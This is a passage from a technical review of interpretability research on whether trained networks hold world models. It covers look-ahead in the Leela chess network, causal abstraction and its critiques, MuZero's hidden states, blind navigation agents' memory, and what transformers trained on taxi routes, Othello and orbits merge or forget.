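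One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information to the square where the first move lands. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention entries in the network, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A probe could also identify the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

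Jenner and colleagues came closest to recovering dynamics with a set of heads that follow the movements of particular pieces, 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. For example, when a knight was due to make the third move, they stopped the knight heads from passing on information from its destination. Blocking the relevant heads reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. The network thus depends on working out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. But Leela's designers supplied some of this knowledge, because the input for each square already encodes which squares a piece could reach from it in one move. Jenner and colleagues recovered future moves and some of the pathways that use them, but not a function that predicts the next board, and they say they don't have a good understanding of the exact algorithm.

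Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh is near the limit. Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play at a time, so Cruz also examined 609 positions where Leela was almost evenly split between two first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela favour the other, as expected if it were comparing them. But the mechanisms depended heavily on the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Cruz concludes that it can't be determined from the evidence whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

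Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations of intermediate layers through Leela's output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead still worked in these positions. Patching the third move's square had the usual kind of effect, and probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

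The later layers seem to override the solution because they favour safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A researcher who had found the look-ahead mechanism and used it to predict Leela's move in such positions would have been wrong.

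### When a description of a network is correct

All these studies describe a network in terms that leave out most of its details. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is correct. Let L be the network and H a simpler description of it. A map τ translates the network's activations into the variables of H, and a second map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The description is correct if, for every intervention I in the chosen set,

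τ(L after I) = H after ω(I).

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the description. The homomorphism that Conant and Ashby borrowed from automata theory has the same form, but with a step in time in place of the intervention.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction therefore assigns each variable its own block of units. The blocks can't overlap, and some units may belong to none of them. Each block must be able to produce every value of its variable, but many activation patterns may correspond to the same value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the theory for interpretability research, calls such a description "lossy".

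Suppose the network that controls a room's heater has a unit u, which is 0 when the room is warm, 1 when it is cold and dry, and 2 when it is cold and humid. The heater comes on whenever u is above 0. An analyst describes the network with one variable, "warm" or "cold", and a rule to heat when the room is cold.

| Unit u | Analyst's variable | Network's action | Action in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
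| 0 | Warm | Off | Off |
| 1 | Cold | Heat | Heat |
| 2 | Cold | Heat | Heat |

To test the description, the analyst starts with a warm room and sets u to 2. The network heats, and the analyst translates the resulting state as "cold, heat". The analyst then reverses the order, translating the original state as "warm, off" before changing the variable to "cold", and the description also gives "cold, heat". The two results match for every other starting value and replacement too, so the description passes every test.

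The network might have a second unit that copies the thermometer reading but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the temperature from it perfectly. But a description that placed the "warm or cold" variable in that unit would fail, because changing the unit would never change the network's action.

The correct description mentions only temperature, but unit u also distinguishes dry cold rooms from humid cold ones. Suppose the network also outputs a value estimate of −1.25u, which matches the Q-values for heating found earlier for cold rooms. Changing u from 1 to 2 then lowers the estimate from −1.25 to −2.5. In the description, the same change replaces "cold" with "cold", so the estimate should stay the same. The two-valued description therefore cannot account for this output, and the analyst needs a variable with three values.

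A world model read out of an agent has passed through two many-to-one maps, one from the world to the agent and one from the agent to the analyst's description. If the description doesn't mention humidity, either map may have removed it. In the Sokoban studies, for example, Bush and colleagues' labels record the direction of the next push from a square but not how soon it will happen. Taufeeque and colleagues found that an agent of the same design keeps separate channels for earlier and later moves, so it had kept information about timing that the labels leave out.

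### Translation maps that are too flexible

A single unit in a trained network rarely corresponds to one variable. Distributed alignment search therefore trains an invertible map that converts activations into new coordinates. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the new coordinates from one run into the other, converts the result back to ordinary activations and completes the run. Training adjusts the map to make the outputs match the description's predictions. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of matches on test data.

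Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function, because one can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that the network has enough units to accommodate the algorithm's variables, that every layer can produce every output, and that different inputs always produce different activations. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can treat each input separately. It can assign the input whatever value the algorithm requires and, after the swap, return any activations from which the network produces the right output.

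Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a model had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The right answer was the recipient's name. The algorithm had a single internal variable, for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, it matched language models with random weights perfectly, although those models couldn't do the task. In tests of a 410-million-parameter model throughout its training, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start, while a linear map's score rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

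Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They also recommend paying attention to generalisation, since the non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences.

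Researchers disagree about whether a linear restriction discards real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store sequences non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

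Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that combine a direction carrying a fact with an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose a heating network has a unit c that encodes wall colour, −3 for white and 3 for blue, and has no outgoing connections. Another unit, t, turns the heater on when it is above 0, and equals −1 in any warm room. Rotating the two units gives new coordinates proportional to c + t and c − t. The sum and difference are −4 and −2 in a warm white room, and 2 and 4 in a warm blue one.

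The researcher copies the first coordinate from the blue room into the white one. The coordinates are now 2 and −2, which convert back to c = 0 and t = 2, and the heater comes on. The network appears to turn on the heater because the walls are blue, although wall colour has no effect on its output. Copying c alone would have exposed the mistake, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which directions to separate. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found features of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

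These objections apply less to the Sokoban and chess results because none of them relied on a map trained to make interventions succeed. Bush and colleagues trained their probes only to predict the agent's behaviour, then found that the probe vectors could also change it. Taufeeque and colleagues edited individual channels, and Jenner and colleagues patched all the activations at a square.

### Whether the test presupposes a causal model

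Richens and colleagues raise a different objection, that using interventions to establish that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. To pass such a test, the agent must adapt its behaviour sensibly when someone changes its internal model. In their view, assuming that it will do so amounts to assuming that it performs well under interventions. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of interventions must already have a causal model.

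In these experiments, researchers measured whether the agent adapted rather than assuming it would, so the test isn't circular. The agent could have failed, and in Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, probe vectors for the agent's own movement usually did fail.

Passing the test also seems to require less than the objection implies. Warming a thermostat's sensor by hand can make it switch off the heating in a cold room, as if the room had become warm, but the thermostat has no model of what heating does. An edit of this kind changes which state the agent takes itself to be in, whereas Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns agents that adapt well when the environment itself changes. An agent can therefore pass the test by using a state representation or a plan, without any causal model.

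The charge is stronger when an edit has no effect. Concluding that the agent lacks a model then requires assuming that an agent with a model would have used it, and Leela's overridden solutions show that this assumption can be false. The charge also applies to distributed alignment search, in which researchers train a map to make the interventions succeed and then count their success as evidence. Testing on new inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because in Sutter and colleagues' experiments even the maps for random networks worked on test data. Richens and colleagues add that methods based on a researcher's labels can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together.

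To test for a transition model specifically, a researcher would have to edit how the agent represents the effects of an action. In the Sokoban agent, a researcher could alter the kernels to encode a push to the right as moving a box two squares, then see whether the agent planned routes that would be correct under the new rule. Taufeeque and colleagues came close to this test when they strengthened the kernels, but they changed how far a plan could extend, not how the agent represented the effect of a push.

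## Evidence on what trained networks merge or forget

An agent may fail to distinguish two states because its task doesn't require it to, because its network is too small, or because its training data never revealed the difference. A researcher may also report that a distinction is lost when the method has missed information the network still has. The rules for merging states cover only the first of these causes, so a lost distinction supports them only if the other explanations are unlikely.

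### MuZero's hidden states

MuZero plans with a learned model that is never trained to predict the true state of the world. One network encodes the observation as a hidden state. A second predicts the next hidden state and the reward for a given action, and a third estimates the value of a hidden state and proposes a policy. Training adjusts all three so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match recorded play for several steps ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, points out that the hidden state need not match the true state, or even contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

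De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained MuZero on the hill-climbing task MountainCar to see what information it keeps (*Visualizing MuZero Models*, 2021). The true state is the car's position and speed, and MuZero's hidden state had four numbers. They encoded a grid of true states and projected the resulting hidden states onto three dimensions. The grid appeared as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others, so MuZero had recovered much of the state space from rewards alone.

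State values rose from one side of the sheet to the other, so some states with similar positions and speeds ended up far apart. For example, one car may be just fast enough to reach the top, while a slightly slower one has to roll back and try again.

If MuZero had to predict only the current value, it could merge all states equally far from the goal, which would flatten the sheet into a line. But it must also predict values after several further actions, and few pairs of states in MountainCar match on all of those. The task therefore has few states that MuZero could merge, and it has no irrelevant feature like the colour of a room's walls. The result is also a picture, which does not measure how much information MuZero lost.

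De Vries and colleagues found that MuZero could represent the same state of the world with two different hidden states, a case the rules for merging don't cover. For one sequence of actions, they first encoded every real observation, then encoded only the first and let MuZero predict the remaining hidden states. The two paths ran through different regions of the hidden space. A probe fitted to the encoder's hidden states could therefore fail on the predicted ones, even if both contained the same information.

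The predicted states were still useful. In one test, the agent saw the true state only every few steps and relied on its own predictions in between. All the versions tested solved MountainCar with an observation every ten steps. One version, which had an added penalty when the two codes diverged, solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode. These results come from a single run and concern routes the agent chose.

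### Predictions for other policies

MuZero's predictions are much worse for actions it rarely takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, it compared the total discounted reward MuZero's model predicted with the total the real game would give.

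When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost exact for short sequences, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest sequences tested (ten steps, or five in Breakout). The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games, and found that the error increased as the agent became less likely to choose the sequence. Finally, they used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander early models were badly wrong about later, better policies.

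These errors limit planning. MuZero normally searches with guidance from its learned policy, which favours familiar actions. He and colleagues removed this guidance, so the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance restored, planning improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. The guidance evidently keeps the search where the model is accurate.

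This resembles the level of merging based on values under a set of policies, which He and colleagues connect to proper value equivalence. If the set contains only policies the agent has followed, nothing constrains the model's predictions for other behaviour. The match is imperfect because the model's errors grew too quickly for it to count as value equivalent, even for the agent's own policy.

Training data are the most likely cause, since the errors vary with how often the agent takes each action. But He and colleagues measured errors in reward, which could arise without any merging, because a model can represent two states differently and still be wrong about what an action does in each.

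### A missing ball

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) later tried to read whole observations from MuZero's hidden states. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen, on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. For familiar positions in the board games, the decoder placed the stones accurately, even after MuZero had predicted a few moves ahead. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared. In Breakout, the decoder could not show the ball even from a hidden state computed directly from the screen.

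The ball's absence from the decoded pictures is best explained by the measuring method and does not show that MuZero had discarded the ball. The agent scored about 359 points in Breakout, which it could hardly have done without responding to where the ball was. The ball covers only a few pixels, so a decoder that leaves it out makes a small error by the usual measure. The pictures also improved when training gave more weight to reconstruction, from mostly wrong at low weights to much better at high weights, while the agent's score stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend.

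Training the decoder jointly with MuZero pushes the hidden state to keep whatever the decoder needs, so an accurate decoded Go board doesn't show that an ordinary MuZero agent keeps one. The joint training does suggest that the networks had spare capacity. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added a similar reconstruction requirement in five other environments. MuZero's performance barely changed, while its model became more faithful to the environment. If limited capacity had forced MuZero to discard detail, the extra requirement should have lowered its performance.

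One observation in Gomoku looks more like information lost because of the task. MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of a game, because nothing in the learned model stops it. The decoded boards then become blurry, but the value estimates still give the right winner for about ten further moves. Once a game is over, only its result affects value, so the optimal-value rule permits a model to merge all the boards that black has won. Guei and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the blur, that MuZero had little training on such positions.

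They also explain how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. In Go, its value estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors partly cancel when the search averages over many positions. But this has limits, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search ran to thousands of simulated moves.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

MuZero receives the screen as input before every move. An agent without vision must store what it learns about its surroundings, so its memory is better for studying forgetting.

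In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents by reinforcement learning to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement. Their memory was 3,072 numbers with no built-in map, and it started each episode empty. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal 95 per cent of the time, mostly by following walls.

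The researchers trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by intersection over union, the shared area of the decoded and true plans divided by their combined area. The plans averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for plans decoded from the memory of an untrained network that was moved along the same kind of path. Some of the detail came from the decoder, which had learned what houses look like. For example, after an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

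A second experiment tested whether the memory was useful for navigation. The researchers copied it into a second blind agent at the original starting point and trained that agent to reach the same goal. Its routes were 85 per cent efficient, compared with 63 per cent for the first agent's, where 100 per cent means always taking the shortest path. Part of this gain didn't come from the memory, because second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, were only about 13 points less efficient than those with the trained memory. The trained memory worked equally well for the journey back, so it can't have been just a list of moves to repeat.

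### Forgotten detours

The first agents often went into a dead end and came out again. In 216 episodes that Wijmans and colleagues labelled by hand, 62 per cent contained at least one such detour, and the average detour took 101 steps. To find out whether the agents remembered these detours, the researchers trained decoders to recover an agent's past positions from its current memory. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was about 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory from a different journey. The decoders made systematically larger errors for positions on detours, and the researchers concluded that the agent forgets the detours.

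They also connect this to the second agent's shortcuts, which left out most of the detours. The shortcuts are weaker evidence of forgetting, since an agent that remembered a dead end perfectly would avoid it too. The decoding errors are more direct evidence, but the researchers divided each error by the distance between the past and present positions. That distance can be small when an agent has looped back, which inflates the relative error.

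If the agents did forget, they lost information that even bisimulation, the strictest rule, allows an agent to discard. Once an agent has left a dead end, the exact steps it took inside no longer affect any future reward or observation. It still needs to remember that the way is blocked, because otherwise it might go back in. The position decoders tested only for memory of the steps.

Wijmans and colleagues attribute the forgetting to both the task and the agent's limited memory, but their experiments don't separate the two. One could separate them by enlarging the memory, or by training the same network on a task that rewards returning to places it has explored. If an agent with a larger memory remembered its detours, capacity would be the better explanation, but if only the new task made it remember them, the loss would be due to the original goal.

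Agents with a depth camera gave a different result. Floor plans decoded from their memory scored slightly worse than those from an untrained network on intersection over union (40.1 against 42.9 per cent), but better on a measure that gives open floor and obstacles equal weight (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). It is therefore unclear whether these agents store a floor plan at all. They have less need of one, because they can look at a wall again when they reach it. This is consistent with Wentworth's theorem, under which an agent has to store only what it won't be able to observe later.

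### Different routes to the same corner

The remaining networks are predictors, trained to continue sequences without ever receiving a reward. They are therefore not goal-directed agents, and results about them apply to agents only by analogy. But researchers can test directly which histories these networks merge.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers trained on directions for Manhattan taxi rides. Each sequence contained a start, a destination and a series of turns. The state is the current intersection and the destination, and the transition function is the street map.

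A common test of such a network is whether its top prediction is legal, which here means that the street exists. Vafa and colleagues show how little this test can reveal. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A network that always gave each column a probability of one-seventh would predict a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, without any information about the board. Two different positions may allow the same moves for a long time before their legal moves differ.

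They therefore compare longer continuations, and count one as accepted if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent.

- The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as different routes to the same corner with the same destination. The network passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

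A network with perfect scores on both tests would merge exactly the histories that bisimulation merges when it compares legal moves instead of rewards. Low distinction scores mean that the network merges too many histories, and a low compression score means that it merges too few. The last column below is from a further test in which the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the network's moves with random legal ones and counted how many journeys or games stayed valid to the end.

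| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

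Almost all of the taxi networks' top predictions were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection with at least 91 per cent accuracy. The networks trained on shortest routes still did badly on every measure in the table. The tests may explain part of this, because they count every legal turn, and training on shortest routes can lead a network to give an inefficient turn a probability below 1 per cent even if it represents the streets correctly. The detour results don't depend on the 1 per cent threshold, and they show that these networks could not recover from an unexpected turn.

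The network trained on random walks is the clearest case of irrelevant detail surviving. It separated different states almost perfectly, but it failed the compression test in half of the cases by treating two routes to the same state differently. The test is strict, because one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation had a 2.3 per cent chance of exposing a difference, the network would fail about half of the time, so the leftover influence of the route may have been slight. The network trained on random Othello games scored 0.98 on the same test, so a high score is possible.

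Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained both that network and the championship one for their board probes. The two share a design, so the difference between them must come from the training data. Random games visit unusual positions, and reach the same position in many ways, much more often than experts' games do. The amount of data also differs, as it does for the taxi networks. The random-walk network was larger than the shortest-route network and trained on about 40 times as much text. But the network trained with simulated traffic did no better than the shortest-route one, even though it was as large as the random-walk network and trained on 14 times as much text as the shortest-route one. This suggests that the variety of routes matters more than their number.

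### Boards with the same legal moves

The 2024 tests examine a network after its training is over. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a trained network learns from further training. They reason that if a network has organised its knowledge around the state of the board, it should generalise from one board to another when it learns something new.

For Othello, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled histories, and recorded the labels it predicted for other histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. Two histories that lead to the same board should always receive the same label, while two that lead to different boards should receive the same label only half the time. The first property gives a score for respecting state, and the second gives a score for distinguishing states.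 Both scores are 1 for a perfect network and 0 for an uninformative one.

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for respecting state (treating identical boards alike) and 0.62 for distinguishing states (treating different boards differently). An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training therefore made the network more likely to treat different boards alike, without making it more consistent about identical ones.

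The researchers suspected that the network was grouping boards with the same legal moves. They split the pairs of different boards by whether both boards had the same legal moves, then recalculated the second score for each group.

| Network type | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Recurrent network | 0.52 | 0.80 |
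| LSTM | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All five types of network were worse at telling apart boards with the same legal moves than boards with different ones. In a related test, the researchers trained a network to output the whole board. When it got the board wrong, the board it produced often allowed exactly the same moves as the correct one.

The loosest rule, which merges states with the same best action, is the closest match. These networks output legal moves, so two boards with the same legal moves require the same output now, even if they will require different outputs later. The loss would then be due to the training task. It does less harm to a transformer than to most agents, because a transformer rereads the whole game before each move and doesn't have to carry the board forward in memory.

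However, this grouping is only a tendency rather than a loss of information, since all the scores in the middle column are well above zero. Linear probes can read almost the whole board from a transformer trained on random games, so that network keeps the information in usable form. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to report whether black or white had more discs, which depends on far more than the legal moves. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not.

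The scores also depend on the amount of new data. With 10 labelled histories instead of 100, the trained transformer's score for distinguishing states was 0.36, and with 500 it was 0.85. The test measures which distinctions a network uses first when it has little new data, so a network can score badly without having discarded anything.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

The same researchers trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems,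 while a simple method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

The theory would predict part of this failure. In these simulations the sun is far heavier than the planets, and the planets don't affect one another, so a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path. A network can therefore predict positions well without keeping track of mass. But Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two true force values from every system in this test, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a version in which the two bodies had similar masses. Neither change produced the right law, so the missing mass can't fully explain the failure.

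*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed and describes the reason as unclear. Too little data seems an unlikely cause, since the transformer trained on 20 billion tokens. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier graph neural network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. The orbits evidently contain enough information, and the difference may lie in which patterns a network learns most easily. None of the rules for merging states accounts for this. They describe what a network can ignore and still perform its task, but a network may also predict well using many local patterns that never combine into one state.

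### Irrelevant features in agents trained on reward

The theory most plainly predicts that an agent can discard features that don't affect reward, such as wall colour, without performing worse. Such features still survived training in both the T-maze agents of Lambrechts and colleagues and the transformers of Li, Zheng and colleagues, although the transformers' choices had largely stopped depending on them.

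Networks hold some of this detail before any training: floor plans have been decoded from an untrained network with a depth camera. Training on reward changes a connection only if the change affects reward, and a stored feature that never influences an action does not affect reward. An agent may therefore keep storing wall colour long after it has stopped responding to it, unless its memory is too small or its training penalises the storage.
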